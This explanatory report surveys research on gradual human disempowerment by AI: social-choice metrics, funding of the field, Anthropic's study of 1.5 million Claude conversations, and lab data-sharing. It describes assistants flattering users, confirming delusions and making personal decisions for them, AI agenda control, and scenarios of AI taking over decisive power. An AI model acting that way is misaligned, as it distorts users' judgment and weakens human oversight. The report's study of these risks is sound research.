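*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) provides a way to measure part of the problem. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux is a policy researcher. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is usually called minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

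They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to settle decisions is spread across possible groups; the size of the minimal coalitions; and the composition of those coalitions, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. The metrics can apply to a cabinet, a company board or a military command, so researchers could compare very different institutions and watch for changes that speed up.

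An invented example, not RAND's, shows how the counting works under the standard definitions. A committee of five decides everything by majority vote. Any three members can carry a motion and no two can, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is all human. Six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and both AIs.

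| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold 60% of the seats, and the three of them can pass anything they agree on. The AIs can't pass anything without at least one human vote, but whenever the people split two to one, the AIs can decide the matter by voting together. Although the share of seats held by people has changed only modestly at this point, almost every minimal winning coalition already includes an AI.

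Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the committee shrank from five people to three, the minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three, and each would need only two members. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group, as in the table. In agenda control, AI systems limit the options that people can choose from. Suppose all five seats remain human, but an AI system sifts twenty proposals and passes on three. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, so counting them would show no loss of agency, but the committee can no longer choose the other seventeen proposals. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called this route the most subtle of the three because people would not know about the options they had lost.

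The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never recover from it. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back. People might have lost the skills to use it. By then, removing AI from so many decisions would also be expensive and complicated.

By itself, the formal condition covers more than AI control. A human dictator satisfies it, and so does a committee of five people that requires unanimity, because the five can only decide anything together. Nobody would call those five disempowered, so anyone using the end state as a warning would also have to check the size and composition of the coalition. Including dictatorships is arguably a strength, since it brings Davidson's concentration of power and Kulveit's loss of human control into one framework.

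Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

- Researchers should develop agency evaluations. Existing tests of AI models cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not whether a model reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences the outcome or filters the options.
- Policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add coalition composition to the AI risks it measures.
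- Governments and other organisations should track the composition of coalitions over time, since no single change is likely to look catastrophic.
- Organisations should test whether they could put people back in charge. That means keeping the necessary staff, expertise and procedures even while AI does the work.

By June 2026 Boudreaux and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which would assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. Boudreaux also suggested watching simpler signs, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one AI system handles. These would be easier to collect than a map of coalitions. They are also relevant to a weakness in the metrics, under which an official who approves every AI recommendation in four seconds counts as a human member of a decisive coalition despite having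 no influence.

Coalition counts also don't measure whether decisions turn out well for people, since a council of humans can impoverish its citizens and an AI system might serve them faithfully. They also don't show whether people's wishes are their own, which is the difficulty Duvenaud raised about measuring any group's influence. The largest omission is the leverage that people without a seat on a committee have because the state needs their taxes, labour and obedience. A modeller could count soldiers as members of the coalition because an order fails if they refuse it, but then someone has to judge whose refusal would matter, which is the historical question that nobody has yet answered.

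Kulveit and colleagues had suggested broader measures, such as AI's share of national income counted separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. These cover more of the argument than RAND's metrics do, but they are proxies that Kulveit and colleagues did not define precisely. An index would need some of these broader measures as well as some of RAND's narrow, exact ones.

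### Where the money comes from

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Tallinn and a few other donors, has the clearest public record. In 2025 it used twelve evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, with six in a main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. The evaluators stated how much they would value giving each applicant more money, software combined their answers, and Tallinn made the final adjustments. The recommendations for organisations connected with this subject were as follows.

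| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on other donors | Track that recommended most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 | Freedom, $749,000 |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | None | Main, $665,000 |
| ACS | $706,000 | $306,000 | Freedom, $689,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | None | Main, $289,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | None | Main, $66,000 |

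The AI Objectives Institute does not appear in the list. Every grant in the table was for general support, so ACS could choose whether to spend Tallinn's money on gradual disempowerment or on the psychology of language models. The records don't show what any of these organisations spent on gradual disempowerment. RAND's summary of the Moon and Boudreaux model lists no funder.

A few people can decide a group's future. The three evaluators in the freedom track accounted for 98% of the amount recommended for ACS. Two were the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethicist Nell Watson, and the third chose to stay anonymous. The six evaluators in the main track, who had the largest budget, recommended $17,000 between them. The fairness track, whose three evaluators included Kasirzadeh, recommended nothing. The fund didn't publish reasons, so the $17,000 doesn't show that the main track's evaluators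 thought little of the work. They may have expected others to fund it. If the freedom track had had three different evaluators, ACS might have received very little.

The amounts are small by the standards of AI safety. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year went to AI. ACS received a little over 2% of that. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a fast transition to superhuman AI, received $2,035,000, nearly three times as much as ACS.

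Forethought relies on private donors. It launched with money from two wealthy donors it didn't name, and a reader complained at the time that this made conflicts of interest impossible to check. Forethought budgeted $4.1 million for 2026 with about 13 staff, or $5.1 million with 16 if it could expand. The $103,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have covered about nine days of the smaller budget. Forethought had enough money to run on that budget until mid-December 2026, and it asked donors for $3.9 million to grow and continue until June 2027. In the autumn of 2026 it was still publishing papers, including ones on the speed of AI progress and on surveillance of space probes.

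Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, was known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It advises donors and distributes money mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2025 the head of Forethought said that Coefficient had evaluated and endorsed the organisation and was recommending it to other donors. Good Ventures, however, had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit its preferences, and the head of Forethought could not say why. A nonprofit can therefore convince the field's main grant evaluators and still not get the money they mostly distribute. Forethought called its own work "pretty unusual" and said that its most sympathetic donors did not give enough to fill the gap easily.

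### What funders have asked for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has come closest to asking for research on gradual disempowerment. For 2026 it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Its freedom and fairness tracks each had a budget of $2 million to $4 million. The freedom track invited proposals for avoiding concentrations of authority and for using AI to strengthen people's freedom, and the fairness track invited proposals on how AI could empower the disempowered. Both calls cover the subject without naming it, but they lean towards beneficial uses of AI, so applicants proposing a historical study, such as one of the British aristocracy, would have to argue that it fits.

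A separate round, again worth $2 million to $4 million, was for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Its organisers fear that AI could replace the human species, and they hope that technology for raising human intelligence will let people keep pace with AI economically. They are responding to the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they assume a particular solution. They invited technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. They did not ask for research on whether enhanced humans could compete with AI that improves every few months, which would seem to come first.

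The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that makes grants on AI risk, has supported organisations and careers more than research on this question. Its grants include general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and funding for the Talos Fellowship, which places people in European policy jobs. These grants may increase the number of officials who would act if an index showed human influence declining, but they don't help build such an index.

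Career advice affects where young researchers apply. 80,000 Hours has a profile of gradual disempowerment that it labels "exploratory", which describes how thoroughly its staff have studied the problem, not how important they think it is. They call the problem potentially very important, say they are very uncertain how likely it is, and think the best contribution for now is probably more research, in academia, think tanks or nonprofits. They also list reasons for doubt: AI may help people solve the problem, there may be no good solutions, and some futures run by AI might be good.

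The neighbouring problem of extreme power concentration has done better. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours ranks it as the second most pressing problem in the world, and 80,000 Hours staff named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking. A few well-argued papers from one small nonprofit thus helped move the problem up a list that thousands of people consult. *Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper, could have a similar effect. But these organisations are closely connected. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder and endorses Forethought, and 80,000 Hours lists Coefficient Giving and Forethought among four places where someone might work on gradual disempowerment.

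MATS offers the most direct way into the field. In the summer of 2025, Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit jointly mentored a fellow there. The fellowship produced *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), which examines how people could lose power permanently even if they could always switch AIs off. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine mentor a newer stream. Their essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that a state or company that no longer needs people's labour will stop investing in people. They now work at Thinking Machines, an AI company that took in their start-up.

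Drago and Laine ask for "tractable" interventions and suggest three kinds of project. The first is a model of the intelligence curse that people can track over time, ideally with a single trend line for job loss as memorable as the best-known charts of AI capability, together with political indicators of falling bargaining power. The second is a more durable replacement for universal basic income, which they distrust because governments could stop paying it. Their examples include dividends tied to the location of data centres, which are hard to move, and a guaranteed share of computing power for everyone. The third, which Douglas also proposed, is technology to prolong the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone. Fellows can propose their own projects, but the mentors must approve them.

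These are good questions, and the stream is looking for historians and political theorists as well as programmers. But a MATS fellowship lasts only a few months, and Drago and Laine want something to comment on every week, which limits the answers fellows can produce. A fellow can sketch a data-centre dividend in that time, but finding out why Norway's democracy survived its oil money, which Drago and Laine also ask, would take much longer.

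### How funding shapes the agenda

These records contain no evidence that a donor has changed a finding or stopped a publication. Davidson criticised the field's central paper while working at a donor-funded nonprofit, and Kulveit advertises the freedom to speak publicly as a reason to join ACS. If funders steer the work, they do it earlier, by choosing what to support and for how long.

The effect of short horizons is the easiest to see. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months, though smaller advances usually arrive within a month of approval. Recipients must apply again for each round, the evaluators change, and a past grant doesn't guarantee another. The total also varies widely from year to year. The figures in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $18 million for 2022, $42 million for 2023, $24 million for 2024 and $35 million for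 2025. A director who can't predict next year's income will hesitate to offer a five-year post, and ACS's contracts of one or two years are consistent with that. Such contracts suit an essay or a small model better than archival history or an annual index.

Having few funders makes researchers cautious, even when their grants are for general support. Tallinn funded every grant in the table above and was an early investor in Anthropic. A group that loses his support has few obvious alternatives beyond Coefficient Giving's donors and a small number of government programmes. The fund's managers seem to recognise the problem. They introduced matching pledges in 2025 partly to make recipients less dependent on the fund, and ACS gets part of its money only if others also give. Matching adds paperwork, and it will make ACS more independent only if the money comes from outside the same small circle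 of donors.

The demand for tractable projects is harder to judge, since some of it comes from researchers. The Forethought team member who doubted that anyone could steer away from gradual disempowerment was giving a personal opinion, and Davidson's case for waiting rests on arguments he made publicly. Forethought might have chosen to work on coups rather than slow drift whoever funded it. Preventing coups also makes a better project, because a coup has identifiable culprits, AI companies can adopt safeguards against it, and a nonprofit can tell its donors when they do. Forethought already advises staff at AI companies on reducing such risks. Nobody can yet report a comparable success against gradual disempowerment, because researchers have not agreed on what would count as one.

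RAND is in the best position to keep up a long series of measurements because it has many clients, established peer review and decades of experience in getting officials to read its reports. If its agency audits go ahead, they would be the first regular test of this kind. The audits will need many years of funding, and ministries and companies will have to let auditors see how they reach decisions.

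## What can AI labs learn from their own usage data?

*Who's in Charge?*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, is the largest study of disempowerment based on an AI lab's own usage data. Two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, though Sharma has since resigned. Douglas and Duvenaud supervised the project.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The study measures situational disempowerment, which depends on how well people understand their circumstances and act within them, however limited those circumstances are. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense if she understands her position and acts on her own values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see accurately, judge or act. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered by that loss.

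Sharma and colleagues illustrate the three forms with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, an AI assistant convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland. In value judgment distortion, she knows the facts but absorbs the assistant's view that economic needs should come first. In action distortion, she knows what she thinks but lets the assistant write her public comment, which misstates her position.

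A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. The rates below are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Form | What a severe case involves | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
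| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe action distortion is the rarest of the three, but moderate action distortion is the most common. Moderate cases include people who regularly ask the assistant to make significant but isolated decisions. For anyone interested in the gradual handover of decisions, the moderate rate may matter more than the severe rates in Anthropic's headline findings.

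The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment, where a user might treat the assistant as a spouse, appeared in 1 in 1,200. Severe reliance, where a user says they can't get through the day without the assistant, appeared in 1 in 2,500. Severe authority projection, where a user might call the assistant "Master", appeared in 1 in 3,900. Distortion potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor.

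The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool now called Anthropic Insights, which shows researchers aggregate patterns but not the conversations themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from none to severe on all seven scales.

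To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on the same seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

Small error rates also matter more when events are rare. A severe rate of 1 in 1,300 corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus had wrongly given a severe rating to just one in 150 of the conversations it read, nearly two-thirds of those 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. In a separate test, the small model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and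 colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### What happens in these conversations

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare, about 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. The first three figures are slightly higher in a chart in Anthropic's summary. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which helps keep the overall rates low.

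Reality distortion came mostly from flattery. Claude often agreed with what users already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", but it rarely invented facts. Some users started with a suspicion that someone was following them and ended with an elaborate account of organised surveillance. In cases of value judgment distortion, Claude typically judged people in the user's life, such as by calling a partner toxic. In cases of action distortion, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives, often over dozens of exchanges.

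In most of these cases, users had asked the AI to tell them whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and they seldom argued with the answer. Reality distortion usually grew worse over a conversation, while the other two forms tended to stay at the same level. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which evaluates whole conversations, similarly found that an AI can go from supporting users to making a decision for them if they press for one. A benchmark that tests single messages, such as *HumanAgencyBench*, would miss this shift.

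The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually affected users. They found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users regretting actions Claude had guided in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to the conversation and say so.

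### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not compare December 2025 with earlier months. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. In a sample of 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, moderate and severe distortion potential became more common, especially after May 2025.

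Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 that May, but the increase took months to develop, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users also discussed more personal topics over the period, but that can't fully account for the increase either, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to describe their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

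The change could also come from improvements in Claude. As it made fewer basic mistakes, people had fewer reasons to complain about broken code, so troubling personal conversations would make up a larger share of the remaining complaints. The data partly fit this explanation. Positive ratings rose from 73% of all ratings in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while software development's share of rated conversations fell.

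Anthropic's summary lists most of these explanations but also states, without qualification, that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing. The evidence supports that claim only for conversations people chose to rate. Anthropic would need to repeat the December measurement regularly, with the same classifier, to find a trend in ordinary use. This would take little effort and would produce the kind of long series that an index of human influence needs.

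### Approval and training

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Users who had apparently acted on false beliefs also gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Ratings were below average when there were signs that value judgment or action distortion had actually occurred, and those signs often included regret. The result for value judgment is doubtful because the researchers could not find a confirmed example to check that classifier against.

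These ratings are a weak guide to what people would choose. Each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. They still matter because labs train their models on human preferences. A lab may train a preference model to predict which of two answers people would favour, then reward the assistant for answers that score well. If people favour answers that take decisions out of their hands, this training could teach the assistant to give more of them.

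Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers checked whether choosing the answers that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest would raise the share that were disempowering. The share changed little in either direction, so the preference model did not favor disempowering answers as users' ratings did, but it did not reduce them either.

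Some examples show how hard disempowerment is to define. In one, a tired user who has not eaten by 1pm asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop working and eat. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored this second answer much lower. The researchers count the first answer as disempowering, but it is hard to see what the user lost by getting a direct answer. They concede that their grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because of such phrases alone.

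Only Anthropic could have run this test, because outsiders don't have its preference models. A lab can also act on what it finds. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In about 6% of these, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed too readily, in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

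Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people pushed back when discussing relationships, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. In a test that started from real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since much else changed between the models. It also can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, so it proposes interviewing people afterwards.

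### From individuals to institutions

These findings, like the scores on *HumanAgencyBench*, concern individuals, not whole societies. Privacy restrictions limited *Who's in Charge?* to single transcripts, so the researchers could not follow one person over time, let alone a ministry or a company. By the paper's definition, situational disempowerment would be zero even if the government no longer needed its citizens, as long as they all fully understood this and acted on their values as far as they could. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

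Software development shows how much the two ideas differ. It had the lowest risk of any domain in the study, and the first filter removed purely technical work. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the research, asked why disempowerment in coding would be harmless. Under the study's definition it mostly is, because fixing a bug rarely involves a person's values. But programming is one of the occupations AI has changed most, so anyone studying workers' loss of leverage would look there early.

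Sharma and colleagues propose a link between the two. They expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before competing with AI systems working alone. If such teams win because they are faster or more capable, but produce work that departs from what people value, important economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

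There is some evidence that people working with AI outperform people working alone. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive on average. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and these were enthusiasts at the company that makes Claude, but the models have improved greatly since.

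The people in the teams would also have to give up judgments that involve values, and there is weaker evidence that they are doing so. More than half of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. They mostly kept strategy and design decisions that depend on taste, though several said this boundary was shifting. Over six months, planning and design grew from 1% to 10% of staff's use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the number of consecutive actions the tool took without human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

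People have since delegated larger tasks to AI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports on Codex, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. In May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users made at least one request that a model estimated would have taken a person more than eight hours. Someone who delegates a full day's work leaves many small choices to the system. The figures don't show whether any of those choices concerned values, or whether users checked them.

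*Who's in Charge?* has some evidence on work that involves power. Anthropic's chart shows moderate or severe distortion potential in about 3% of conversations on legal and government topics and 1.2% of those on business and finance. But these were consumer conversations, and many were probably about a user's own tenancy dispute or tax return, so they provide little evidence about how officials draft regulations.

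Finally, the distortions would have to lean in the same direction, because errors that differ from person to person would partly cancel out. This is plausible when millions of people consult the same few models. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant expressed more of its opinions. In the forest example, if thousands of people asked the same assistant for help with their comments and it leaned slightly towards development, officials would get a false picture of public opinion. An AI lab could look for such a lean by comparing the views users express in their requests with those in the drafts they receive.

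The link is therefore plausible, but nobody has observed it yet. It is also not the main route to disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The hammer maker understood his situation, so even a perfectly honest assistant would not have helped him keep his staff.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, which could take on some of the system-level questions. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, leads it, and its staff includes several hires from universities and other labs. The Institute combines three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research follows their effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Institute is also starting work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system.

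Its agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May as *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, covers economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in use, and AI that speeds up AI research. It doesn't mention gradual disempowerment by name, but several of its questions concern parts of the problem:

- What happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models?
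- How can anyone detect and prevent a decline in critical thinking as people defer more to AI?
- How much influence do workers have over changes in their professions, and can they keep it?
- How does the concentration of AI use among firms affect labour's share of income?
- Who should be able to slow AI research if AI systems are doing most of it?

AI labs are especially well placed to study the question about shared beliefs, because a single university or nonprofit would struggle to see what millions of people ask AI and how it answers. The Institute also asks whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, as central banks use interest rates to manage inflation. If they could, societies would have more time to adapt, but the companies would also gain a power over the economy that voters never gave them. The agenda asks whether using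 that power would benefit the public.

The agenda has less on politics. It includes questions about surveillance, repression and ways to share the gains from AI, but not about whether governments will keep listening to citizens whose work they no longer need. Usage data would be little help with that question and would also give an incomplete picture of displacement, since a company that stops hiring junior lawyers leaves no record of it in Claude's conversations. The Institute can partly fill this gap with surveys, and it plans a monthly one on how people see AI affecting their work.

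The Institute promises to publish more detailed usage figures, more often, and to give early warning of disruption. It offers four-month fellowships to outsiders who want to work on its questions. Three external research groups have also used Anthropic's data in a pilot, according to the company's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

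OpenAI has published a good deal on work and emotional reliance, but less on whether people are losing influence. Through OpenAI Signals, it regularly publishes figures on who uses ChatGPT and for what. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks belonging to an occupation other than the user's. A shop owner might ask for help with a contract. That gives the shop owner new abilities and may also mean less work for a lawyer, but the messages can only show the first effect.

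Researchers can also read the same behaviour in opposite ways. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, co-wrote a 2025 study which found that people mainly used ChatGPT to support their decisions. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), the company took this as a sign that AI improves jobs more than it replaces them. Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the users or ChatGPT made those decisions. Neither reading shows what employers will do, since an employer could still replace a worker who finds a chatbot helpful.

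OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went beyond transcripts by matching ChatGPT use with users' survey answers and running a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, as MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. The trial randomly varied the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Asking users how they feel is still clearly better than inferring it from their messages.

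OpenAI's newest effort is closer to the political side of the subject. Its Strategic Futures team started a blog in August 2026. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that the team's main question is how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. The posts give their authors' views, not the company's.

Microsoft researchers have studied both displacement and reliance. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues matched 200,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations to the tasks that make up each occupation. Translators, writers and sales staff were among those whose work overlapped most with what Copilot could do. They cautioned that overlap doesn't show whether employers will cut jobs or wages. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people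 who used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically.

Google DeepMind has approached the system-level problem through theory. Its April 2025 safety paper names four kinds of risk, as Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reports. One of them, structural risk, covers harm that arises when AI agents interact and no single system is at fault. That is close to gradual disempowerment, but the paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, according to The Decoder. Later that year, Tomašev and colleagues at the company asked in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) how far markets in which AI agents trade with one another should be sealed off from the human economy, so that a failure in one would not spread to the other. Records of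 what agents buy, sell and decide without human approval would help answer that question, and would be more directly relevant to gradual disempowerment than people's conversations with chatbots.

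## Can outside researchers get the data they need?

Researchers outside the AI labs have mostly had to learn how people use chatbots from analyses that labs publish or from public collections of conversations. Anthropic itself considers neither sufficient for independent research.

The labs' analyses reflect real use on a large scale, but the labs choose the questions, the categories and the sample. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes a typical analysis, based on a million conversations from February 2026. The analysis covers Claude.ai and Anthropic's API, through which companies build Claude into their own software. It shows which tasks people bring to Claude and how experienced users differ from newcomers. An outside researcher who wants to know whether managers still read what Claude produces for them depends on Anthropic to study that question.

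The best-known public collection is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users got free access to the chatbot in return for permission to publish the records. Anyone can read the conversations, so researchers can choose their own questions and check the answers by hand. But people who use a free research service are not typical, and WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, which makes it a poor source for studying professional work such as drafting contracts.

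### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose questions to investigate with its usage data: the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes no AI company had done this before for public, independent research. It chose the groups without an open competition, looking for expertise it lacked and for groups it already knew and trusted to put up with a rough first attempt.

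The partnerships began in February. Each group proposed a study and wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, such as whether the assistant pushed back at any point. Anthropic Insights counted the answers to questions with fixed options. For open-ended questions, it grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude described each cluster. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, and the groups tested their questions on WildChat and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions.

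Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, the company's coding tool, over a period that included the release of a new model. All the conversations came from people on free or individual paid plans. Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, who would account for most use by organisations.

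The groups received only counts and cluster descriptions. Anthropic's staff first read every cluster and altered or removed those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. These clusters accounted for 3% to 4.3% of the conversations reviewed in each study. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading.

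Anthropic's review rights covered user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described its tool, but the contract did not let it block a finding for being inconvenient. These terms are generous for corporate data, but the company still paid for the runs, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share.

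Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic planned to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

### Consequential work, mostly under human direction

Only Stanford's group has finished. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted 249,834 conversations by their stakes, based on whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much harm it could do. About 34% contained no task to judge. The table gives the rest, with shares recalculated as percentages of all conversations. "Reworked" means the user significantly adapted Claude's output.

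| Stakes | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations | Reworked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% | 46% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's own team | 24% | 16% | 49% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% | 60% |
| High stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% | 52% |

According to Anthropic's summary of the pilot, over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The bottom two rows add up to 56% of conversations with a task, but only about 37% of all conversations. The threshold for "consequential" is also fairly low if it includes a careful email to a client. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with earlier research suggesting that people keep important work for themselves. High-stakes work was most common in legal and financial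 guidance, where it made up about 24% of conversations.

The group also rated who was in charge, on a five-step scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. That share was 59% for making presentation slides and 5% for personal medical guidance.

This is the most reassuring result in the study, but it doesn't rule out that users hand over decisions in the way *Who's in Charge?* describes. A user who tells Claude to judge a quarrel and write the reply leads the conversation but leaves the judgment to Claude. Shao and colleagues also found that 41% of conversations had the lowest score for breaking work into steps, because users asked for the whole result at once. The researchers call this delegation, which is in some tension with the claim that users stay in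 control.

The findings for the highest-stakes work are also ambiguous. Users were least likely to take Claude's output unchanged there, at 13%, but they also reworked it less than they did for consequential work. Instead, more of them asked for explanations (21%, against 11% for consequential work). Shao and colleagues first treat this as close scrutiny and later warn that it may weaken oversight where it matters most. Both could be true of different people, since someone who asks what a contract clause means may be checking it, or may be unable to judge it and about to sign anyway.

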